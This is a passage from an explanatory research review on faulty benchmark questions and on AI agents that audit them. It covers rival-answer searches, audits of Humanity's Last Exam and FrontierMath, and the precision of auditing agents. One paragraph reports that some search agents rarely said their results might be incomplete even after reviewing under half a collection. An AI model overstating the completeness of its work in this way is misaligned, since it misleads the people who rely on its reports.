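With p = 0.1 and h = 0.5, this gives a chance of 5.3% after one empty hunt, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three. If the starting share p were instead the 28% that Zhou and colleagues found, the chance after two empty hunts would be about 9%.

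Nobody has measured how often an agent finds a second correct answer when one exists, but a related task gives a rough idea. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every matching document in collections of up to 291,000. On half-size samples of the collections, Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.9% of the matches on average, while two OpenAI models found 62.8% and 69.6%. On the full collections, the OpenAI models found only about half. All three models were good at recognising matches when they had just 100 documents to sort, so they missed most of the others because their searches didn't find them.

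A hit rate of one half is therefore plausible for a strong agent, but it may be optimistic, because about one document in twenty in these collections was a match, whereas a question may have only one rival answer on the whole web. Zhang and colleagues also found that the OpenAI agents rarely said their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. An agent's statement that no rival answer exists is therefore weak evidence without a record of what it searched.

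The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because some rivals are easy to find and others are nearly impossible. In the extreme case, every hunt finds the same half of the rivals and misses the rest. The average hit rate is still 50%, but after one empty hunt the chance of a rival is 5.3%, and further empty hunts don't lower it.

Searches by the same model come closer to this extreme because they tend to start with similar queries. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes four runs of one agent on a question from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. All four opened with almost the same query, retrieved the same wrong award number from a different paper and used up their search budget without finding the record they needed. Each query builds on earlier results, so runs that start with similar queries tend to remain similar.

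The runs also draw on the same prior knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where agents got the key information in their queries on BrowseComp-Plus. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses rather than something it had retrieved, and the share passed 60% later in the search. If a model has never heard of a rival answer, it can't guess the name in any run and can find it only by following a lead in a document.

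*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of overlap on a different task, rough numerical estimation. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers from one model worth about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between different models was lower, at 0.591, but 30 models would still be worth fewer than two independent ones. These figures may not apply to searching for a second correct answer, since overlooking an answer is a different kind of error from misjudging a quantity. They suggest, though, that changing the model helps more than repeating a run.

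Which models to combine is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. The estimation study found no clear difference between pairs from the same model family and other pairs. Using models from different developers takes little extra effort and may help, but the strongest models may still miss the same alternative answers.

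Having the same agent search again also has a limited effect. *Harness-Search* (2026) includes an auditor that can reject an agent's decision to stop searching. In 1,667 cases where the agent had stopped without all the key documents, further searching found at least one missing document only 347 times, or 21%. If a second search found only 21% of the rival answers that the first had missed, the chance that a rival answer exists after two searches found none would be about 4.2% instead of 2.7%.

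*LiveBrowseComp* went further than most papers in checking its own 335 questions. It ran four models eight times each on every question, and people checked every answer against each of the question's conditions. If those 32 runs were independent and each had a 50% chance of finding a second correct answer, the chance that one remained would be about 1 in 39 billion. The paper does not claim this and says that "absolute uniqueness cannot be guaranteed".

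Their runs were also attempts to answer the question, which makes them less effective at finding a second correct answer. A model has no reason to keep searching once it finds the reference answer, so when that answer is easy to find, every run can miss another correct one. An agent that already has the reference answer can use its whole run to look for a different one.

Multiple hunts are more useful when they use different methods. For totals and changed answers, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues use two hunters. One starts from documents that list candidates, and the other starts from the names of known candidates. Both still search ClimbMix through the same keyword index, so they may miss a rival if the document describing it uses words that no query contains, unless they find a lead on the live web. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues consider it infeasible to rule this out, because that would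 mean checking all 553 million documents.

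## What have audits of expert-written exams found?

Auditors have checked two of the hardest exams for language models, *Humanity's Last Exam* and FrontierMath, and in both they disputed or corrected more answers than the exams' makers had expected. The evidence for a search question is usually somewhere on the web, but the evidence for a specialist's exam question may be only in one old paper or in a calculation that takes a day, and few people can judge either.

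### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The exam's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, invited specialists to write questions and offered a prize pool of $500,000. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models of 2024. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since the model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

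A model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the contributor's. When the contributor was mistaken, a model that worked out the true answer was also marked wrong, so the question passed. The filter therefore removed many sound questions and almost none with wrong answers.

Suppose that a share e of the submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, that the models answer a sound question correctly with probability p, and that they never happen to repeat a contributor's mistake. After the filter, the share of questions with a wrong reference answer is

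e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

If 5% of submissions have wrong answers, the result depends on how good the models are:

| Sound questions the models can answer | Wrong reference answers after the filter |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

This way of collecting questions gets worse as models improve. The organisers counted 70,000 attempts and 13,000 questions that passed. If only 3% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. The real share is unknown, partly because contributors could try several versions of one question. Retrying also carries a risk, because a contributor can defeat the models by making the wording less clear.

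The brief human reviews were unlikely to catch these mistakes. Reviewers had graduate training, but a few minutes is seldom enough to check an answer that the contributor chose because hardly anyone knows it. Organisers and selected reviewers then chose the final questions, and after publishing the exam, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam when it tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in those subjects. Its literature agent, Crow, checked the recorded answers and rationales against published research, and human experts reviewed a sample. FutureHouse concluded that 29% of the answers (about 93), plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, conflicted directly with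 peer-reviewed evidence. The margin covers sampling error but not mistakes by Crow or the experts.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the disputed answers a little more loosely, as "incorrect or misleading". FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

One disputed question asks for the beyond-use date of a single-dose ampule from the moment of puncture in a sterile environment. A beyond-use date is the time after which a pharmacist must no longer use an opened medicine. The reference answer is one hour. In the rationale, the contributor cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing sterile medicines. The contributor concedes that immediate use is best practice but argues that the chapter allows an hour.

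FutureHouse, however, read the chapter to mean that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, not ampules, and that ampules must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. In the terms used for search questions, the "ampule" condition fails because a passage about vials can't support it.

FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake. A slide from a 2019 presentation on the California pharmacy board's website can be read as allowing an hour for ampules. According to FutureHouse, AI research tools often repeat this error. A verifier agent that accepted the slide would mark the wrong answer "supported" and could cite a real quotation as evidence. To catch the error, the agent has to open the standard itself and notice which container the relevant sentence is about.

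Other disputes are less clear-cut. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and its reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that chemists predict it to be a solid, and that some people question whether such a reactive element is "noble". Published tables of the noble gases in terrestrial matter omit oganesson, so someone who follows them would probably answer radon, the rarest naturally occurring noble gas.

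The contributor could reply that oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the other noble gases, and that it is certainly rare, since almost no atoms of it exist. Both answers are defensible, depending on how one reads "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter", so the question's fault is better described as underspecified wording than as a wrong answer.

The reference answer to a third question, about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, is nectar. FutureHouse found no record of this. One study of stomach contents in the wider insect group that includes snakeflies found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. FutureHouse called the answer "widely contradicted", which overstates the evidence. The study doesn't rule out a recorded observation elsewhere, and FutureHouse acknowledged that someone might have published one that a keyword search can't find. Under FineVerify's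 rules, the verdict would be "not found". If the 29% includes many cases like this one, part of it reflects missing support rather than wrong answers.

### Why the organisers counted fewer errors

In a later version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers responded with a figure of 15.4% for the whole public set. It came from an audit in which students from leading US universities worked through a sample of 200 questions in full, which gives a margin of error of about five points either way. When a student objected to an answer, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The author may know a fact that the student missed, but including the author also gives a say to the person with the most reason to defend the answer.

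After FutureHouse published its result, the organisers ran a second review on biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When the organisers recounted the same reviews, treating a question as disputed if even one expert disagreed, the figure rose to 25%. They regard this stricter rule as close to the one FutureHouse used.

The two audits' figures, 29% and 18%, differ by 11 percentage points. Changing the rule accounts for 7 of those points. The remaining 4 are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two sets of questions also differed slightly because the organisers included health. The two groups may therefore agree on how often an expert objects to an answer, but they differ over what to do when another expert disagrees with the objection.

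The 7 points are questions that at least one expert objected to but that the fuller procedure did not count as flawed. They make up 28% of all questions with an objection. If the 82% of questions that the fuller procedure did not count were all sound, then these objections were all mistaken, and about 8.5% of sound questions drew one. Two reviewers working independently on each question would produce this rate if each wrongly objected to only about 4% of sound questions.

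Under the one-dissenter rule, the count also grows with the number of reviewers, so it depends on the size of the panel as well as the quality of the exam. About 20% of the sound questions would draw an objection from at least one of five reviewers who make mistakes at the same rate.

The organisers' rule has the opposite weakness. The lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows of a paper that refutes the answer, just as a single reviewer sometimes knew of the paper that confirmed it. Counting votes can't distinguish these cases. Publishing the evidence behind each objection, as FutureHouse did for its examples, would be more useful because readers could judge the ampule and snakefly questions separately.

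### Repairing the exam

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba and on its Qwen models, went through all 2,500 questions and tried to repair the faulty ones. Their first stage decided which questions could stay as they were:

1. Outside experts judged whether the problem, the answer and the rationale were each valid.
2. Several models attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the reference answer.
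3. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They kept a question only if they found positive reasons to trust both the problem and the answer.

The experts used the models' answers only as a reason to examine questions more closely. If strong models all failed on a question, the experts might look again for a hidden assumption or a wrong reference answer. They did not treat agreement between the models and the reference answer as proof that it was correct.

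In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and had to preserve what each question was meant to test. Models also proposed repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. The repaired questions then went through another check, in which a model had to mark any uncertain case as wrong.

The first stage passed 668 questions (27%) without changes. The second produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%), and the remaining 689 (28%) stayed uncertain.

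The 73% figure does not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong, because many repairs changed only the rationale, which has no effect on scores. The second stage was also limited to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions from fields with less settled standards of proof generally went to the uncertain group, even when no one had found a fault in them.

Among the questions that failed the first stage, results varied by subject. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, experts judged more than 92% of the problem statements valid but found 37% and 38% of the answers wrong, respectively. In engineering and the humanities, they judged fewer than 30% of the statements and answers valid and marked most of the others uncertain rather than wrong. The humanities results therefore mainly reflect how hard the questions are to check.

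One repaired question is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, or part of a word, and a target model accepts the proposal t with probability

r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The reference answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors can calculate the two probabilities in slightly different ways, with different rounding. An engineer might see this in practice, but it comes from the hardware, not the method. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 1.

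### What the repairs did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both the full exam and the questions whose problem or answer the repairs changed.

| Model | Full exam, before | Full exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
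| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30 | 38 | 14 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

These results also give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affect scoring. If the rest of the exam stayed the same, a model's gain on the full exam comes entirely from the repaired questions, so dividing that gain by the gain on the repaired questions gives the share of the exam that was repaired. This share is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95/38.04) and four other models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. So Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. This still slightly overstates the number of wrong answers, because some repairs only fixed notation.

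The estimates for this one exam now range from 15% to 73%, mostly because they count different things:

| Auditor | Questions | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Sample of the public set | Disagreement that survives discussion | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement under the fuller procedure | about 18% |
| Organisers | The same | At least one expert objects | 25% |
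| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | Problem or answer changed | about 26% (inferred from scores) |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published evidence | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Not accepted as originally written | 73% |

On the full exam, the repairs broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max but did not otherwise change the order of the models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5.1 to 1.8. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

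Every model also did better on the repaired questions than on the full repaired exam. For Gemini 3 Pro the difference was less than a point, but Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall. The reason may be that the exam was filtered to remove questions that 2024 models answered correctly. Sound questions had to be hard to pass this filter, but an easy question could pass if its answer key was wrong, and models can get credit for it now that the key is corrected.

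Models' higher scores may also partly reflect agreement with other models, which helped to propose the new answers. The scores therefore can't serve as independent proof that the repairs are right. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this problem, but Zhai and colleagues don't measure how often the experts rejected an answer that the models favoured.

The exam asks models to state how confident they are, and its calibration error measures how far that confidence departs from their accuracy. Repairing the questions also reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on them from 63 to 28, so much of the model's apparent overconfidence came from errors in the reference answers or the problems. When the experts repaired a faulty problem statement, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Low confidence may help an auditor decide which questions to read first,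 but a shift of this size is too small to identify individual faults.

### When there is nothing to look up

An agent like Crow depends on somebody having published the relevant fact. In research mathematics the question may be new, so the auditor has to derive the answer again. One of the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired shows how this works. It asks for a formula for the dimension of a certain space in algebraic geometry, written H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)), for every whole number n. A standard result called the Euler sequence expresses this space as what is left over when a space of dimension (n + 1)² is mapped onto one of dimension (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. The answer is therefore the difference:

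(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

For n = 1 this gives 4 − 3 = 1, and for n = 2 it gives 9 − 6 = 3. The recorded formula looked plausible but gave different numbers for these small cases, which showed it was wrong. An auditor can often refute a general formula this way without finding the mistake in its derivation. If a question's answer is a single number, the auditor has to generalise the problem before there are small cases to test.

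FrontierMath consists largely of problems with single answers. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its first version for Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so that a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing one.

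These rules make cheating hard, but they also make errors hard to see, because nobody can find the solution in a textbook and a wrong twelve-digit number looks much like the right one. The low chance of guessing an answer does help the auditor. If two independent derivations give the same large number and it differs from the reference answer, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the reference answer is wrong or both derivations share a mistake, such as the same misreading of an ambiguous definition.

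Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity before Epoch AI accepted it. Besiroglu and colleagues arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems. They considered this error rate similar to those of other major benchmarks and planned to lower it with more reviews and rewards for finding errors.

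The estimate stood until 11 May 2026, when Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but put off publishing new scores until people had checked the flags. It didn't name a model or describe a procedure in the notice, so other groups can't repeat the review or tell how much of the work the AI did.

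A month later, on 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives separate counts for Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
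| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The final 42% is higher than the third that the May review flagged. Epoch AI may have found more fatal errors during the human check, or it may have fixed smaller ones too. The changelog doesn't separate the two or give the number of mistaken flags.

Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of faulty problems, but Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 found there, compared with only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers. A wrong answer to a research-level problem is probably harder to correct. The review may also have missed more of the faulty problems in Tier 4, since the models it used were less likely to notice a wrong answer if they could not solve the problem.

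### Why the first reviews found so little

Second reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems in the 2024 sample. If 42% had errors, the reviewers caught about one faulty problem in eight. This comparison is rough, because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and may have changed its standard for what needs correcting. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of sample unless the sample was very small.

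The errors in FrontierMath probably come from the difficulty of its problems. A solution that takes days has many steps where its author can make a mistake, and a reviewer who follows the author's argument instead of solving the problem independently can easily miss it. The selection effect in *Humanity's Last Exam* can't explain these errors, because the best models of November 2024 solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath's problems. Even if its makers had kept only problems that the models failed, they would have discarded almost no sound ones, and the share of wrong answers would hardly have risen.

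Paying a second mathematician to spend days on every problem would have been a better check, but expensive. AI could not replace that mathematician in 2024, but by 2026 it could, at least for many of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4 on the uncorrected version of the benchmark. A model at that level can attempt every problem from scratch, and people can then concentrate on the problems where its derivation differs from the recorded solution.

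### What happened to FrontierMath scores

The errors limited the score that a perfect mathematician could have achieved on the old version. If every corrected or removed problem in Tiers 1 to 3 had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, that maximum would have been only 57%. It was probably higher, since some corrections may have clarified the wording without changing the answer. If we count only the third of problems with fatal errors, it was about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% is much closer to either maximum than to 100%, and many of the problems it failed may have been impossible to pass with a correct solution.

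In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that version 2 "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities", with Anthropic's Fable 5 in first place. Some of any increase over the old scores comes from the corrected answers, because models now get credit for right answers that were previously marked wrong. Separating this effect from real progress requires running the same model on both versions. Determining whether the corrections changed the ranking would also require comparing Fable 5 with the same rivals on the old version.

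Corrected answers can also help to detect memorisation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. A model that had memorised the solutions would have repeated wrong answers that are almost impossible to guess, and would lose those points on the corrected version 2. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the withheld ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Checking whether the model reproduced specific wrong answers would be a more sensitive test than comparing these totals, but it would have to exclude mistakes that a solver could naturally make without having seen the solutions.

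### A milder case from competition mathematics

Not every difficult mathematics benchmark has so many errors. Omni-MATH-2 is a cleaned version of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Its editors changed 647 of 4,428 problems (14.6%) and labelled another 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading against an exact answer. Their aims included making the formulas display properly and the problems easier to interpret and grade automatically. The 14.6% is therefore a count of edits, not wrong answers, and can't be compared directly with FrontierMath's 42%.

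Competition problems have an advantage over newly written ones because organisers, contestants and teachers have usually worked through them before they enter a benchmark. The editors graded five models with two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, and even on the cleaned set the choice of judge changed both the scores and the ranking. When people examined a selection of the judges' disagreements on clean questions, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. An auditor who treated those disagreements as signs of bad reference answers would have spent nearly all the time rechecking sound questions.

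## How often do people confirm what an agent flags?

Epoch AI didn't say how many of the flags in its FrontierMath review turned out to be mistaken. The usual way to find out is to have people check a random sample of flags. The share they confirm is an estimate of the agent's precision.

Auditors often report two figures for confirmed flags, because an agent's reason for flagging a question can be partly right. The strict figure counts only flags where the agent identified the actual fault. The lenient figure also includes flags where the agent noticed something real but described the wrong problem or only part of the right one.

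Reviewers usually read the agent's argument before they decide, which may make them too ready to agree. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had people check a model's verdicts on whether recommended items were in a catalogue, and the labelling form showed them the model's verdict. The paper's test for this bias had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, so it could easily have missed the bias.

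### From precision to a headline rate

Precision also depends on the base rate, b. If r is the recall and f the share of sound questions that the agent wrongly flags, then

precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

Take an agent with 60% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and give it two datasets of 1,000 questions:

| | 10% faulty | 30% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 60 | 180 |
| False flags | 45 | 35 |
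| Precision | 57% | 84% |
| Share of questions flagged | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| Share flagged × precision | 6% | 18% |

The last row matters for audits that report a headline rate. Multiplying the share flagged by the precision removes the false flags but doesn't count the faults the agent missed, so the result is too low in both columns.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues' system, Auto Benchmark Audit, has two agents. One, the collector, takes a benchmark's name and web address, downloads the files, and writes a program that lists every task with its wording, reference answer and grading script location. It also writes notes on how the grading works.

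The auditor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, then examines one task per session. It can read and search files and run commands, and it must cite a file for every finding. In static mode it sees only the task and its grading material. In trajectory mode it also reads recordings of agents attempting the task. Wang and colleagues say a static audit costs about $0.60 per task on average, so the whole run would cost roughly $20,000.

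To rate a finding's severity, the auditor imagines giving the prompt, without the tests, to five competent developers in the field, and asks whether most of them would produce something that the tests accept. A hard task with clear instructions gets a 0, and so does a vague task that all specialists would read the same way. An issue is minor (1) if a specialist can work around it, although some would choose a reasonable reading that the tests reject. It is major (2) if it makes the task unsolvable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable auditors will disagree about borderline cases.

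In static mode, the auditor reported at least one major issue in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks, or 25.7%:

| Domain | Tasks | Major issue | Minor issue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
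| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Rates vary much more between individual benchmarks. The auditor found major issues in 137 of 500 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (27%), but in only 5 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. In mathematics and science, about two thirds of the issues were in the wording. Wrong reference answers are counted under grading problems, which are a smaller group, so the 25.7% rate covers much more than wrong answers.

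### What the reviewers confirmed

Wang and colleagues had people review three samples of flags. The third comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real reported bugs that a coding agent has to fix.

| Flags | Reviewed | Confirmed strictly | Confirmed at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

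One confirmed flag concerns a question from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark about images. The question asks what kind of place a painting was made for, and the reference answer is a royal palace. The auditor recognised the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* in the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the right answer is a religious institution.

One partly confirmed flag concerns a task in Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The task asks for three researchers, but the grading script checks only two of the names and would accept a different researcher with the same name. Another Toolathlon task requires agents to cite official sources for a list of models. The auditor objected that the only source the script accepts for one model is somebody's personal copy of its code, but the human reviewer rejected this flag. Wang and colleagues don't give the reviewer's reasons, and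 the objection seems plausible, so some of the unconfirmed 27% may be real faults.

The strict figure is based on only 56 flags, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 60% to 83%. Trajectory mode's 92% is higher, perhaps because a recording can show a reasonable solution failing the tests, but it comes from a single benchmark. The two modes' results also often differ. Across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, static mode rated as major an average of 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found. They regard this overlap as support for static mode, but it also means that an auditor without the recordings misses nearly half of those issues or rates them as minor.

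### What this does to the 25.7%

If 73% of major flags are right, the obvious correction is to multiply 25.7% by 0.73, which gives about 19%. Using the lenient figure instead gives about 23%. Both estimates are rough, for several reasons, some of which could make them too high and others too low.

The 19% estimate leaves out faults the auditor missed. Dividing it by recall, the share of real faults the auditor finds, would correct for this. On three sets of known faults, the auditor's strict recall was between 62.5% and 83.3%, which would raise the estimate to between 23% and 30%. The headline figure may therefore be about right because false flags and missed faults cancel out. This is only an illustration, since the recall tests used an older model and other benchmarks.

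The reviewers also judged individual issues, whereas the headline figure is a count of tasks. The 8,819 flagged tasks had 14,024 major issues, about 1.6 each, and a task is faulty if any of its issues is real. If a task has two issues, each with an independent 73% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 93%. The share of flagged tasks that are faulty is therefore probably higher than 73%.

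A bigger uncertainty is whether the sample represents the whole collection. Wang and colleagues drew the static-mode flags from 12 benchmarks that developers use to present new models. Across the 11 with published task counts, the auditor flagged 14% of tasks as major, compared with 27% in the rest of the collection. None of the 12 is a medical or safety benchmark, although those two domains account for 38% of all flagged tasks.

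If the auditor's error rates are the same everywhere, its precision should be higher on benchmarks with more faulty tasks. But a high flag rate can also come from one misunderstanding repeated across a benchmark. The auditor flagged 195 of 200 tasks in ClinBench and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. Each may have a real defect that affects nearly every task, or the collector may have misread how the benchmark works. Reviewing a few flags from each would probably show which, but the human check didn't include either benchmark.

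There is a more careful correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the share of questions flagged, F, is a mixture of correct and false flags:

F = rb + f(1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives

b = (F − f) / (r − f)

For the invented datasets, this gives (0.105 − 0.05)/0.55 = 10% and (0.215 − 0.05)/0.55 = 30%, which are the true values. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction, which dates from 1978, for scores that a model assigns.

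Estimating r and f is difficult because people have to label enough faulty questions to measure r and enough sound ones to measure f. If a small sample gave a false alarm rate of 12% instead of 5%, the first dataset would appear to have a base rate of −3%. Negative rates also occurred in the catalogue study, where one dataset had only three human labels of the rarer kind and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

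*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close together, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. Reusing r and f on a new dataset also assumes that the agent behaves the same way there, which is a strong assumption for 168 benchmarks in nine domains.

An agent's own severity or confidence ratings cannot replace these labels. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar auditing tool, BenchGuard, and warns that the tool's ratings are not calibrated and that experts still have to review its findings.

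### Scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores on five benchmarks that publish results for each task, leaving out the tasks that trajectory mode had flagged. Removing tasks with either major or minor flags raised models' scores by 10.5 points on average. The leading entry on SWE-bench Verified went from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when they removed only the tasks with major flags. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the leader went from 82.2% to 90.8%, or to 87.7% with only the major-flag tasks removed.

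A higher score doesn't show that the removed tasks were faulty, because removing the hardest tasks from a sound benchmark would also raise every score. Wang and colleagues checked whether the auditor was just flagging whatever the agents had failed. On most benchmarks it also flagged a fair number of tasks that the agents had passed, which makes this concern less serious. A stronger test would compare the gains with those from removing the same number of equally hard tasks that weren't flagged.

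Removing all flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified also changed the rankings. The top three stayed where they were, but one entry rose eight places and another fell eight. These moves are less dramatic than they look, because places 4 to 15 in the new ranking span only 0.8 points, which is at most four tasks.

### When the agent can test the answer

In text-to-SQL, a model gets a database and a question in plain English, and has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The reference answer is also a query, so an auditor can run it and inspect the result. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents SAR-Agent, an auditing agent that runs on OpenAI's o3.

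At each step, SAR-Agent writes a small query to test one aspect of the reference query, runs it on the database and uses the result to choose the next test. It then reports whether the question is ambiguous and whether the reference query is correct, and suggests a repair if the query is wrong. It took about five steps and $0.44 per question on BIRD Mini-Dev, and about eight steps and $1.11 on the more complex Spider 2.0-Snow.

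Some of the errors can be found by reading the question and its query. One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. A Spider query gives latitude and longitude in the wrong order. Other errors can only be found by checking the data. For several questions about California schools, the reference query also includes school districts, because the annotators had labelled the column that distinguishes schools from districts as not useful. About 58% of the faulty questions in both benchmarks involved a misunderstanding of the data or its layout.

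Jin and colleagues reviewed every flag. Two of them judged each one independently, running their own queries, and all four discussed any disagreement. They then looked for similar errors in questions the agent had not flagged, and for BIRD they added the errors found in an earlier audit by SQL experts at the company Arcwise.

| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 498 | 121 |
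| Flagged | 274 (55.0%) | 79 (65.3%) |
| Confirmed | 228 | 70 |
| Precision | 83% | 89% |
| Faulty after all checks | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

A flag counted as confirmed if at least one of the agent's stated reasons held up, which is an easier standard than requiring a strict match on every issue.

Multiplying the share of questions flagged by the share of flags confirmed can give a misleading error rate. On BIRD, 55.0% × 83% gives 45.8%, but people eventually found errors in 52.8% of the questions, which is closer to the 55.0% that the agent flagged. The gap between 45.8% and 52.8% is 35 faulty questions that were not among the agent's confirmed flags. Arcwise had reported 23 of them, and the search for similar errors apparently found the other 12. Even 52.8% may be too low, since nobody reviewed all the unflagged questions.

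SAR-Agent's precision is also high in large part because so many of the benchmark questions are faulty. It raised 46 unconfirmed flags on BIRD, where 235 questions had no known error, so its false alarm rate was roughly 20%. On a dataset with 10% faulty questions, an agent with that false alarm rate and 87% recall would have a precision of only 33%, and reviewers would reject most of its flags.

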